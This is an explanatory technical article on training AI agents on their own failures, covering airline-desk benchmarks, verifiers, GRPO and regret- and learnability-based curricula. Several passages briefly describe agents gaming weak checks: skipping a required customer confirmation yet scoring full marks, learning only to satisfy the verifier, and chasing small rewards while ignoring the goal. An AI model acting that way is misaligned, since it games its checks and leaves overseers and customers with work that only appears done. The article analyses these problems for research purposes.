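# Training AI agents on the failures they make in new environments

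## How a failure-driven training loop works

In failure-driven training, developers run an AI agent in settings it has not trained on, record where it fails, work out which skills it lacked, and train it on new tasks that call for those skills. An *agent* here is a language model that can use software tools as well as reply in text, for example to search a database or book a ticket.

For example, an agent might handle customer service for an airline whose database is new to it. A passenger with gold membership wants a basic-economy seat and two checked bags. The airline's written policy, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, gives gold members two free bags in that cabin, so the agent needs to look up the membership tier before it books. It skips the lookup and charges for both bags. The booking tool accepts the charge because the agent enters the number of paid bags itself. A second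 model reads the record of this failure along with many others and identifies the missing skill as checking the conditions before acting. A program then generates new bookings and cancellations, with invented passengers, that an agent can handle correctly only if it checks, and the agent trains on them.

The gold member is an illustration, but *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. A simulated customer asked to cancel a basic-economy ticket bought 14 days earlier without insurance. The policy didn't allow this, but the agent called the cancellation tool without checking any of the conditions.

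### Environments, tasks and verifiers

The airline desk is an *environment*, which consists of a state, the actions or tools allowed, and how the state responds to them. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the original version in *τ-bench*. Its state is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through 13 tools. A policy document sets the rules, and another language model plays the customer.

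A *task* is one goal within an environment, with a way to check whether the agent reached it. The *verifier* is the program or grading model that runs this check. In the airline environment, it compares the final database with the one correct outcome and looks for required facts in the agent's replies. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, and a *trajectory* is the record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and result.

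The verifier determines which failures a training loop can detect. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark with the same kind of service desk, requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before making it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that under their scoring, an agent could skip the customer's confirmation and still get full marks, because the database ends up the same. A loop that relies on such a verifier counts the attempt as a success.

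### The four steps

*Testing* runs the current agent on a set of tasks without training it. The tasks' verifier marks each resulting trajectory as a success or a failure.

*Diagnosis* turns the collected trajectories into a short list of missing skills or weak environments. Kang and colleagues use a language model for this. The model first reads the tool calls, results and final replies and drafts a list of skills, each with a fixed name and description. It then labels each skill in every trajectory as not needed, present or lacking. A skill stays on the list if it was lacking in at least 10% of the failed trajectories and its error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes.

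The loop compares failures with successes because a lapse that is about as common in both does little to distinguish them. Suppose the agent skipped the policy check in 60% of the failed trajectories that called for one and in 55% of the successful ones. The skill would drop off the list, even though the lapse is common, because the gap is only five points. In the actual airline and retail data, checking preconditions made the list in all ten repeated analyses. This shows that the diagnosis is stable, but it is weaker evidence that the missing check caused the failures, since the same model with the same prompt could misdiagnose them the same way each time.

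*Generation* uses a skill description, some example failures and the tool definitions to produce *targeted tasks* and a verifier for them. Kang and colleagues have a model write a program that builds each task from a random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. Each seed produces a different case, with its own passenger, records and correct end state. The tools keep the names and formats they have in the original environment, so that the agent can use what it learns when it returns to that environment.

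*Training* on the targeted tasks changes the agent's *weights*, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds. One pass through all four steps is a *round*, and the changing selection of tasks that the agent trains on is its *curriculum*. Kang and colleagues describe a single round, while *Agent-World* (2026) repeats the cycle with new test tasks each time.

### How training changes the weights

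These systems mostly train by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example solutions to copy. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its language model picks words partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training rule then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

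How hard an attempt pushes on the weights depends on its *advantage*. A common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group.

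If the agent tries the gold member's booking eight times and gets it right three times, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every word and tool call in a trajectory shares the trajectory's advantage, so if a failed attempt contained a good flight search, the search becomes less likely along with the mistake. This is one reason to build tasks around a single skill, because each trajectory then has fewer good steps that could be penalized for a mistake elsewhere.

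If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0, and so is r − mean for each attempt. The formula would then divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator or by discarding the group, as Kang and colleagues do. In both cases, the eight failures contribute no update. Eight successes also contribute none, because r − mean is again 0 for each attempt. Some versions of GRPO also penalise drift away from a reference model, and that penalty can still change the weights, but it carries no information about the booking.

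*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. The update from a group is the contrast between its successful and failed attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for k successes in G attempts equals √(k(G − k))/G. With eight attempts, that multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.48 for three successes, 0.33 for one and zero for none. If the agent solves a task one time in twenty, about two-thirds of its groups of eight will contain no success and so produce no update. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. The share for a booking desk could be quite different, but it would be calculated the same way.

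There are several ways to reduce this waste. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose attempts all got the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this throws out the hardest tasks and steers training towards tasks of medium difficulty, so it makes more attempts at hard tasks instead. A failure-driven loop writes its own tasks, so it can also generate an easier version of whatever the agent got wrong. Kang and colleagues instruct their generating model to aim for tasks that the untrained agent solves 30–60% of the time, and to treat a success rate under 15% as too hard. They also ask for partial credit. In one of their environments, an agent that makes the right change to the database but tells the customer the wrong thing gets 0.3, so attempts can differ in reward even when none fully succeeds.

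A frequent failure is not necessarily a good one to train on. Regret (the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's) and learnability (p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate) are two proposed measures of how useful a failure is for training.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Claims about these loops nearly always include the word "unseen", and it covers three quite different tests.

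The mildest test is a new task in a known environment, with the same airline, tools and policy but a different passenger. An agent can pass by memorizing this airline's baggage rules, which is useful to the airline but is little evidence of how the agent would perform at any other business.

A harder test uses new environments from the same generator. For example, an agent trained on a synthetic airline and a synthetic shop might be tested on a synthetic library that the same program generated. The facts are new, but the tool names, the wording of error messages and the way the difficulty is hidden will tend to follow the same patterns, which an agent can also learn. The test environments that *Agent-World* calls held-out are of this kind, since they come from the same pool as its training environments.

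The hardest of the three tests uses environments from outside the generator, which other people built for other purposes. Success there is the best evidence that the agent has learned to check conditions in general, not just the kinds the generator produces.

A transfer test by Kang and colleagues shows how much the choice of training environment can matter. They used ToolSandBox, a separate benchmark of 129 tool-use scenarios, each scored from 0 to 1. The untrained model completed 19 scenarios perfectly and averaged 0.411. When the diagnosis and training targeted ToolSandBox itself, those figures rose to 26 and 0.552. When they targeted *τ²-Bench* instead, the agent reached 20 and 0.482 on ToolSandBox without further training. About half of the gain in average score carried over, but only one of the seven extra perfect runs did. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills transfer.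 That may be partly right, but one extra scenario in 129 is weak evidence, and both benchmarks test conversational tool use.

A task can also influence training without being in the training set, so *held-out* properly means kept out of both training and diagnosis. For their coding experiments, Kang and colleagues used a collection of tasks that does not overlap with the test for both diagnosis and training. For customer service, they derived the list of missing skills from failed trajectories on *τ²-Bench*, the same benchmark on which they report the improvement. The agent trained on synthetic tasks, but failures on the benchmark had shaped those tasks. The improvement is real, but it was measured in an environment already used for diagnosis.

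### What the loop is not

Unlike a failure-driven loop, a fixed dataset doesn't change in response to what the agent does. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the difficulty of the data stays the same while the agent's ability changes, so examples start out too hard or end up too easy. Sorting the examples from easy to hard, the classic form of curriculum learning, improves their order but adds no new material.

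Random task generation can produce unlimited new tasks, but it doesn't use the agent's past results to choose them. The airline agent would get new bookings, refunds and seat changes in whatever mix the generator produces, including many it can already handle. This is the obvious alternative to a failure-driven loop. It takes less work because nobody has to diagnose failures, and with enough tasks, some will exercise the missing skill by chance.

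Other agents learn from failure without any change to their weights, by adding to their notes, revising their prompt or acquiring new tools. The airline agent might add an instruction to look up the membership tier before booking. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) counts both this method and weight changes as self-evolution, provided that the change persists and comes from the agent's own experience. A developer can read, correct or delete a note, but the note works only if the model has it in its context and follows it. A weight change works without a note, but it can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Either method can use the same diagnosis of a failure, so a good result from new notes would be evidence for the diagnosis but not for the training.

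### Kinds of evidence

Theory can identify which failures an agent would learn most from, given stated assumptions about the agent and its scores. Mazes, games and simulated terrain are simple enough for researchers to control the difficulty and watch the curriculum change, but they are very different from practical work such as staffing an airline desk. Reports on complete systems show whether the whole loop raises scores on difficult benchmarks, but seldom which part of the loop is responsible, because the agent has had extra training as well as a diagnosis. Isolating the effect of one part requires a *matched comparison*, in which two methods use the same amount of training and differ only in the feature being tested, such as whether the agent trains on diagnosed or random tasks.

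Audits check whether the tasks work and whether a recorded failure was the agent's fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a case involving the same airline policy, which forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets any passenger change cabin. GPT-5 concluded that a passenger could upgrade first and then switch flights, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, given the same clauses, refused. A verifier that accepts only one reading will mark the other as a failure, and the diagnosis may then attribute that failure to a missing skill when the real problem is an unclear rule. Long runs show whether the agent loses old abilities (*forgetting*) and whether the curriculum shrinks to a few kinds of task (*narrowing*), which a single round cannot show. Experiments on unsafe behaviour apply the same method to harmful failures, where an agent that only learns to satisfy the verifier would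 be a more serious problem than in airline customer service.

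## Theory: which failures are worth training on

The simplest rule for choosing training tasks, to train where the agent fails most, stops working as soon as the generator can produce an impossible task. Suppose the airline generator sometimes writes a request for a flight that isn't in the database, with a verifier that expects a completed booking. The agent fails every time, so the request gets the highest priority, but training on it teaches the agent nothing. The problem gets worse if the generator learns to lower the agent's score, because impossible tasks do that most reliably. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a maze generator that walls off the goal.

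### Choosing tasks as a game

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Each setting of these features, written θ, gives one task, which the literature calls a "level", and Θ is the set of all settings. At the airline desk, θ would specify the passenger, the records and the request. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and U_θ(π) is the average total reward it earns on task θ, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

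The game has two players. A task-setter chooses θ, and a learner adjusts π to raise its own score. The task-setter's payoff determines the curriculum. If the payoff is the same for every task, the tasks are random. If the payoff is the learner's score with a minus sign, the result is the rule of training where the agent fails most. Dennis and colleagues propose a payoff equal to the learner's *regret*:

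Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

Regret is the best score any policy could get on a task minus the learner's score. It is zero on a task the learner has mastered, and also on an impossible task, because even the best policy fails there.

An example from the same paper shows the difference this makes. Policy A scores 0 on both of two tasks. Policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, which no policy can solve. Choosing the policy with the higher worst score would select A, which solves neither task, even though B's worst regret is only 1, compared with 100 for A.

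Averaging scores over random tasks can also favour a policy that fails a solvable task. In another example, one policy scores 75 on all five tasks, where 75 counts as a success. Five other policies each score 100 on four tasks and 0 on the remaining one, for a higher average of 80. The first policy has a worst regret of 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

### The guarantee and its conditions

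A *minimax-regret* policy is one whose largest regret over all the tasks in Θ is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that the learner has such a policy if the game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The learner loses whatever regret the task-setter gains, so the result follows from a classical theorem that equilibrium play in such two-player games minimises the worst loss.

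Low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent solves its tasks, but a further theorem gives two conditions under which the learner at equilibrium solves every solvable task. First, the gap C between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group, which is always true of pass/fail scoring. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable task. That policy's regret is always below C, because it succeeds wherever any policy can. A policy that failed a solvable task would have a regret of at least C, so it couldn't be minimax-regret.

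The guarantee covers only the tasks in Θ. If the generator produces only airline-booking tasks, the guarantee does not extend to library tasks, even if training reaches an exact equilibrium.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this too in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, which presents ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to tasks with high estimated regret. In practice, developers train for a fixed number of steps.

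Calculating regret also requires the best possible score on each task, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses the difference between the two agents' scores as the task-setter's reward. The full guarantee then requires the antagonist and the task-setter to act as one player and find the best joint response to the learner. Without that coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

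The guarantee is even weaker for a method that trains partly on random tasks. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) analyses Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which generates tasks at random, stores those with high scores for learning potential and returns to them later. If a regret-maximising task-setter supplies a share q of the training tasks and random generation supplies the rest, the learner's worst regret at equilibrium is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q) of the optimum, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the learner's highest and lowest possible scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and an even split, the bound is 1, which is the largest possible regret, so the bound gives no guarantee. At q = 0.9, it is 0.2. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend running the agent on random tasks only to score them, and updating its weights only on the stored ones.

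### Estimating regret

PLR has no second agent, so Jiang and colleagues estimate regret from the learner's own attempts. Both of their estimates use a *value function*, V(s), which is the agent's learned prediction of how much reward it will still collect from situation s. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ is the discount on later rewards. It is positive when things go better than the agent predicted.

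*Positive value loss* adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight, and replaces any negative total with zero. It then averages over the T steps of the attempt:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. A high score means that the agent did better than it expected, which suggests that it still has something to learn. Jiang and colleagues warn that the estimate is highly biased, because it depends on what the current policy achieves and not on what the best policy could achieve.

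*Maximum Monte Carlo* removes some of that bias by using the highest total reward that the agent has ever earned on the task, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

If the airline agent has completed a certain booking once and predicts a reward of 0.2 throughout, the estimated regret is 0.8. If it has never completed the booking and correctly predicts 0, the estimated regret is 0, even if a better agent would succeed every time and the true regret is 1. The estimate is also 0 for an impossible booking.

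Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo both miss the hardest solvable tasks. Positive value loss ignores attempts that go worse than predicted, as attempts at hard tasks tend to, and maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good attempt. Their alternative scores a task by how far the agent's results fall short of the best value it predicted along the way. Impossible tasks would then score high if the agent is too optimistic, so they set the score to zero for any task the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible tasks, but also solvable ones where the agent hasn't yet had a lucky attempt.

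More sampling helps only up to a point. *PACE* (2026) notes that estimates based on complete attempts avoid the value function's bias but are noisier and take more computation. In maze experiments, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues also found that both estimates track the agent's success rate better than they track regret. A more basic obstacle for language-model agents is that GRPO compares attempts with one another and trains no value function, so neither formula can be used without adding one.

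### When regret cannot be reduced

Even exact regret can lead to a poor curriculum. Beukman, Coward and colleagues show this with two T-shaped mazes in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). The goal is at the left end of one maze and the right end of the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0. A policy suited to the maze would get 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes and training can't lower it.

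The task-setter can also choose ordinary mazes, in which the agent can learn to find its way. Success there earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so the regret is at most 0.9. A task-setter that maximises regret will always choose the T-mazes, picking each one half the time, and the agent will hardly ever see a maze from which it could learn. The game is still at equilibrium, and the agent's policy is still minimax-regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all, because its worst regret is the unavoidable 1.0. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*. The theorem about solving every solvable task doesn't rule it out, because no single policy succeeds in both T-mazes.

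An airline desk could have the same problem. Suppose the verifier expects an aisle seat for some passengers and a window seat for others, but the simulated customer won't state a preference and the records don't contain one. The agent can only guess, and a loop that ranks tasks by regret will keep selecting these bookings.

Beukman and colleagues' repair solves a series of games. The first is the ordinary regret game, which in the example selects the T-mazes. The next game removes those mazes and freezes the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur in them. The task-setter then looks for the highest regret among the remaining tasks, and the agent can change its behaviour only in situations it can distinguish from the frozen ones. This repeats until no tasks remain. Regret on the earlier tasks can't change because the behaviour there is fixed, and the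 worst regret on the remaining tasks can't rise because the agent can always keep its old policy.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several stores of tasks, filled one after another. They tested it on a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, or 10 and −10 when the task-setter hides the answer. Random guessing on a hidden answer earns 10 × (1 − 63)/64 ≈ −9.7 on average, and the best possible score is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. PLR, given exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi learned to pull the correct lever every time the answer was visible. When it was hidden, both methods succeeded about once in 64 attempts.

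These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues built them to contain irreducible regret, which they acknowledge has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. ReMiDi also has to determine whether a trajectory could have occurred in an earlier task. This is easy in a small deterministic maze, but when a language model plays the customer, almost no two conversations are identical, so a developer would need a looser test of whether two situations are the same.

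### Learnability

A different approach is to ask how much the agent can learn from a task now. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and let X be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of X is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of X² is also p. The variance is therefore

Var(X) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call this quantity *learnability*. They take the definition from Tzannetos and colleagues, whose *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derives a rule for choosing tasks from simple learning problems. In two such problems, choosing the most learnable task gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

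Rutherford and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument. The agent needs successes to learn from, and p is its chance of getting one, while 1 − p is its room for improvement. If the best policy always solves the task, 1 − p is also the regret, so learnability is regret multiplied by the chance of success. A task that the agent solves once in a hundred attempts then has a regret of 0.99 but a learnability of 0.0099.

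Learnability doesn't prevent stagnation, however. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so the mazes get the maximum learnability of 0.25 although there is nothing to learn. The lever game is less of a problem, because guessing there succeeds only once in 64 attempts. A success rate near 50% can mean that the agent is partway to mastering a skill, or that the outcome depends on chance. Two ways to distinguish these cases are to train further and see whether the rate rises, or to check whether the agent had the information it needed.

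Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, try to give the 50% target a stronger theoretical basis. They compare the starting model with the best policy that training could reach under a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from that model. They claim that the distance between the two is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the starting model's success rate. This bound peaks at p = 0.5, but it doesn't hold for every β. At p = 0.9 and β = 1, their exact formula for the distance, ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, gives about 0.035, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.045. The bound is a good approximation of the distance when the penalty is strong, but with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the distance is greatest near p = 0.1.

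The agent may have the most to learn from fairly hard tasks. The case for p = 0.5 is instead based on how much information a fixed number of attempts provides. Bae and colleagues report that filtering out both very easy and very hard problems improved training in mathematics, and the faulty bound doesn't affect that result.

With partial credit, the formula becomes an upper limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average μ, their variance is at most μ(1 − μ). *SCOPE* (2026) uses this limit to justify a filter that keeps tasks with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The filter excludes tasks whose variance must be low, but the tasks it keeps may have none. If all eight attempts at a task score 0.3, the task passes the filter but produces no update.

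### The chance of a mixed group

On a pass/fail task, GRPO needs a mixed group, with both successes and failures. If the attempts are independent, all eight succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate p | Regret, if the best policy always succeeds | Learnability p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
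|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At a success rate of 1%, the agent needs about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one it can learn from. At 50%, it can learn from nearly every group. Regret and the chance of a mixed group move in opposite directions over the lower half of the table, so a loop that ranks tasks by regret can spend most of its computing time on groups the agent can't learn from.

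The curve is also fairly flat in the middle, so there is little reason to aim for exactly 50%. Kang and colleagues' target of a 30–60% success rate gives a mixed group at least 94% of the time, and even their cut-off of 15% gives one 73% of the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that three other measures of the signal also peak at 50%. One is the number of success–failure pairs in a group of eight, which is 16 when the group splits evenly and 7 when it has a single success. They caution that 50% is a target for the strength of the signal, not necessarily the best curriculum overall.

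Estimating p, the agent's success rate on a task, can take a lot of compute. By default, Rutherford and colleagues' method runs the agent on 5,000 random tasks to select 1,000. This takes little compute in a fast maze simulator, but much more when each attempt is a long conversation. Low success rates are also hard to measure from a few attempts. An agent would have to fail 299 times in a row before a developer could rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. After eight failures in a row, the task could be impossible, the verifier could be broken, or the agent could be solving the task one time in twenty.

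### From a failed task to a training task

A failure can therefore be useful for diagnosis and still make a poor training task. Suppose a rebooking requires six separate checks, and the agent remembers each one half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, so only 12% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. The failed trajectories still help identify the missing skill, because they contain many skipped checks. A booking that requires only one of the checks is a much better task for practising that skill, because the agent succeeds 50% of the time and 99% of the groups are mixed.

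The easier task has to keep the step that the agent got wrong. If that step was looking up the passenger's membership tier, and the generator puts the tier in the request, the success rate will rise but the agent will no longer practice the lookup.

Zhu and colleagues change how hard a task is without rewriting it. When one or two of eight attempts succeed, their method replays the opening steps of a successful attempt and has the agent continue from there. When six or seven succeed, it replays the opening steps of a failed attempt to make the task harder. The method adjusts the length of the replay to bring the success rate towards 50%. It can't help with a task on which all eight attempts fail, because there is no success to replay. Training also excludes the replayed steps, so if the membership lookup is among them, the agent gets no practice at it.

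In a test on a small model learning mathematics, ordinary training took 211 steps to converge. Making the hard problems easier reduced this to 186, and also making the easy problems harder reduced it to 110. Most of the saving appeared only with the second change, which a loop that uses only failures would never make.

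## Experiments in mazes, games and simulated terrain

A maze on a small grid is good for testing this theory. A program can generate any number of levels, check whether the goal is reachable in each one and calculate the shortest route. When an agent fails, researchers know whether the level was possible, which is often unclear for a failed airline booking. Attempts also take little compute, so researchers can measure transfer by running a trained agent on thousands of new levels, or on mazes that people designed by hand, and counting how many it solves.

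### Learned task-setters, replay and editing

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent sees only a small area around it. PAIRED's task-setter is a trained network that places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. The learner and the antagonist each make several attempts at the maze. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the learner's average. If faster solutions score higher, the task-setter gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. As the learner improves, those mazes get harder.

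The agents then attempted hand-designed mazes they had never seen. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained by a task-setter that minimised their score did so in 10%, and agents trained on random levels never did. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so 18% is only nine successes. Training on random levels was good enough for the easiest tests, which had scattered obstacles and no long corridors.

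A learned task-setter is hard to train because it places every object before it receives any reward, and it can end up producing similar levels. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports fixes, including a bonus for more varied choices, that make PAIRED perform comparably to methods that replay stored levels.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) stores and replays random levels instead of using a learned task-setter. It ranks the stored levels by estimated regret and chooses among them with weights of (1/rank)^(1/β), where a smaller β concentrates training on the highest-ranked levels. It also reserves a share of the probability for levels it hasn't used recently, since their scores may be out of date. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that PLR's agents had a solve rate of just under 80% on a set of hand-designed mazes.

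Unlike PLR, ACCEL builds on good levels it has already found, by editing levels on which the agent has just trained. In the mazes, it starts from empty rooms and makes random changes such as adding a block or moving the goal. It runs the agent on each edited level without updating the agent's weights, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high. This works if a small edit usually changes the regret only a little, so that levels similar to a useful one are often useful too. ACCEL's solve rate on the same hand-designed mazes was close to 100%.

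ACCEL also trained a simulated two-legged walker on rough terrain. Its levels became about as complex as those of POET, an earlier evolutionary method, with less than 0.05% of the simulated steps. POET evolves a population of agents while ACCEL trains one, and that difference may explain much of the reduction, rather than ACCEL's use of regret to choose the edits.

### What the regret estimates select

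PLR and ACCEL both rely on estimates of regret, and Rutherford and colleagues tested whether those estimates are accurate in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that uses distance readings to navigate around obstacles. They took an agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 random levels, 250 in each of ten bands of the agent's success rate. On solvable levels, a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises.

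Of the two usual estimates, maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the problem is the value function, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its future reward well.

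As a result, PLR and ACCEL, which are meant to find an agent's weaknesses, mostly gave agents levels they could already solve. Averaged over training, agents succeeded in 85% of attempts on the levels PLR stored using positive value loss, and in 97% on those ACCEL stored using maximum Monte Carlo. The average learnability of the stored levels was 0.01 for both methods, out of a possible 0.25.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), periodically runs the agent on a large batch of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Its agents solved the selected levels 59% of the time, and the levels' average learnability was 0.22.

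Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and ran each trained agent ten times on each. They picked out the levels on which each agent did worst, then ran it on them again so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't distort the result. On these worst levels, agents trained with SFL did better than those trained with the other methods, both in JaxNav and in the standard grid mazes. The methods differed much less in their average results over all the levels. In a version with four robots, SFL beat every other method, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels. SFL needs many extra attempts to choose its levels, so in the single-robot experiment they gave it fewer training updates to keep its computing time similar to ACCEL's.

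A further experiment suggests that the estimates of regret were at fault, rather than the theory. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with a score of 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), using only levels they knew to be solvable. This is close to selecting by true regret, and it worked as well as learnability. Without the check for solvability, the same score did poorly because impossible levels scored highest. Regret is therefore a good guide in this setting, but only if the developer can identify impossible levels.

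### Building the maze as the agent explores

Selection by learnability also has a weakness. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the grid mazes. In most random levels, the agent can walk around the door. Only a few levels require it to fetch the key first, and these are the hardest to learn. They also become harder to find by random sampling as the mazes get larger.

DEGen, which Mead and colleagues published in January 2026, brings back the learned task-setter but has it generate each part of the maze only when that part comes into the agent's view. The task-setter's reward for each part depends on what the agent does next. PAIRED's task-setter, by contrast, gets one reward for the whole maze, including parts the agent never visits.

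The reward comes from a new estimate of regret, called Maximised Negative Advantage. For a stretch of n steps starting at situation s_t, it is

G_t = V_max − (r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n}))

where V is the agent's prediction of future reward and the part in brackets is how the stretch turned out. V_max is the highest value that the same calculation gives at any point along the stretch. The method averages G_t over stretches of different lengths and over all the steps of an attempt.

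Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start, reaches a spot where it predicts 0.9, then gets lost and receives nothing. The shortfall over the whole attempt is 0.9, ignoring the discount. Positive value loss would score the attempt at zero, because the result was worse than every prediction the agent had made.

In 13×13 mazes without keys, DEGen roughly matched the replay methods. When the mazes had keys, DEGen did best, followed by PLR using the new estimate. PLR with either of the older estimates did very badly. All three versions of PLR drew levels from the same random generator, so the choice of estimate must account for most of the difference between them. SFL also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an attempt contains too little information when a few levels are much harder than the rest.

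When Mead and colleagues trained agents on 17×17 and 21×21 mazes, DEGen's lead grew. But they gave each method the same number of updates to the learner, and DEGen took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, so the results don't show which method would do best with equal computing time. They also say that replay may be preferable in small mazes.

### Language models as task-setters

All of these task-setters arrange pieces that a programmer has supplied. A language model can also change the rules, or add equipment that makes a difficult skill easier to practise. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes two early steps towards this, both from 2024. EnvGen, by Zala and colleagues, used a language model to design game environments through structured settings files. Eurekaverse, by Liang and colleagues, used one to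 write simulator code for the terrain on which robots trained. The 2026 paper's own system, DiCode, has a language model write whole levels as programs.

DiCode trains an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and fights through dungeon floors. Each new level starts from an existing "parent" level. The agent must solve the parent at least half the time, and any existing variants of it less than a quarter of the time. DiCode favours eligible parents with high learnability. The language model Qwen3-235B receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates on that level and in the real game. It describes a new level in words, then writes code for the layout, starting equipment, rules and goal. DiCode runs each program briefly and discards those that crash. At least 20% of each training batch comes from the real game.

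In one early level, the agent learned to make iron armour with ready-built workstations and plenty of resources nearby. Once the agent was good at this, the language model wrote a variant that removed the help and extended the goal.

The agent also gets a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Craftax gives small rewards for simple actions such as eating and collecting wood, and without the bonus the agent would pursue those rewards and ignore the goal. The language model would then get a low success rate and classify the level as too hard, even though the problem was the agent's incentives rather than a missing skill.

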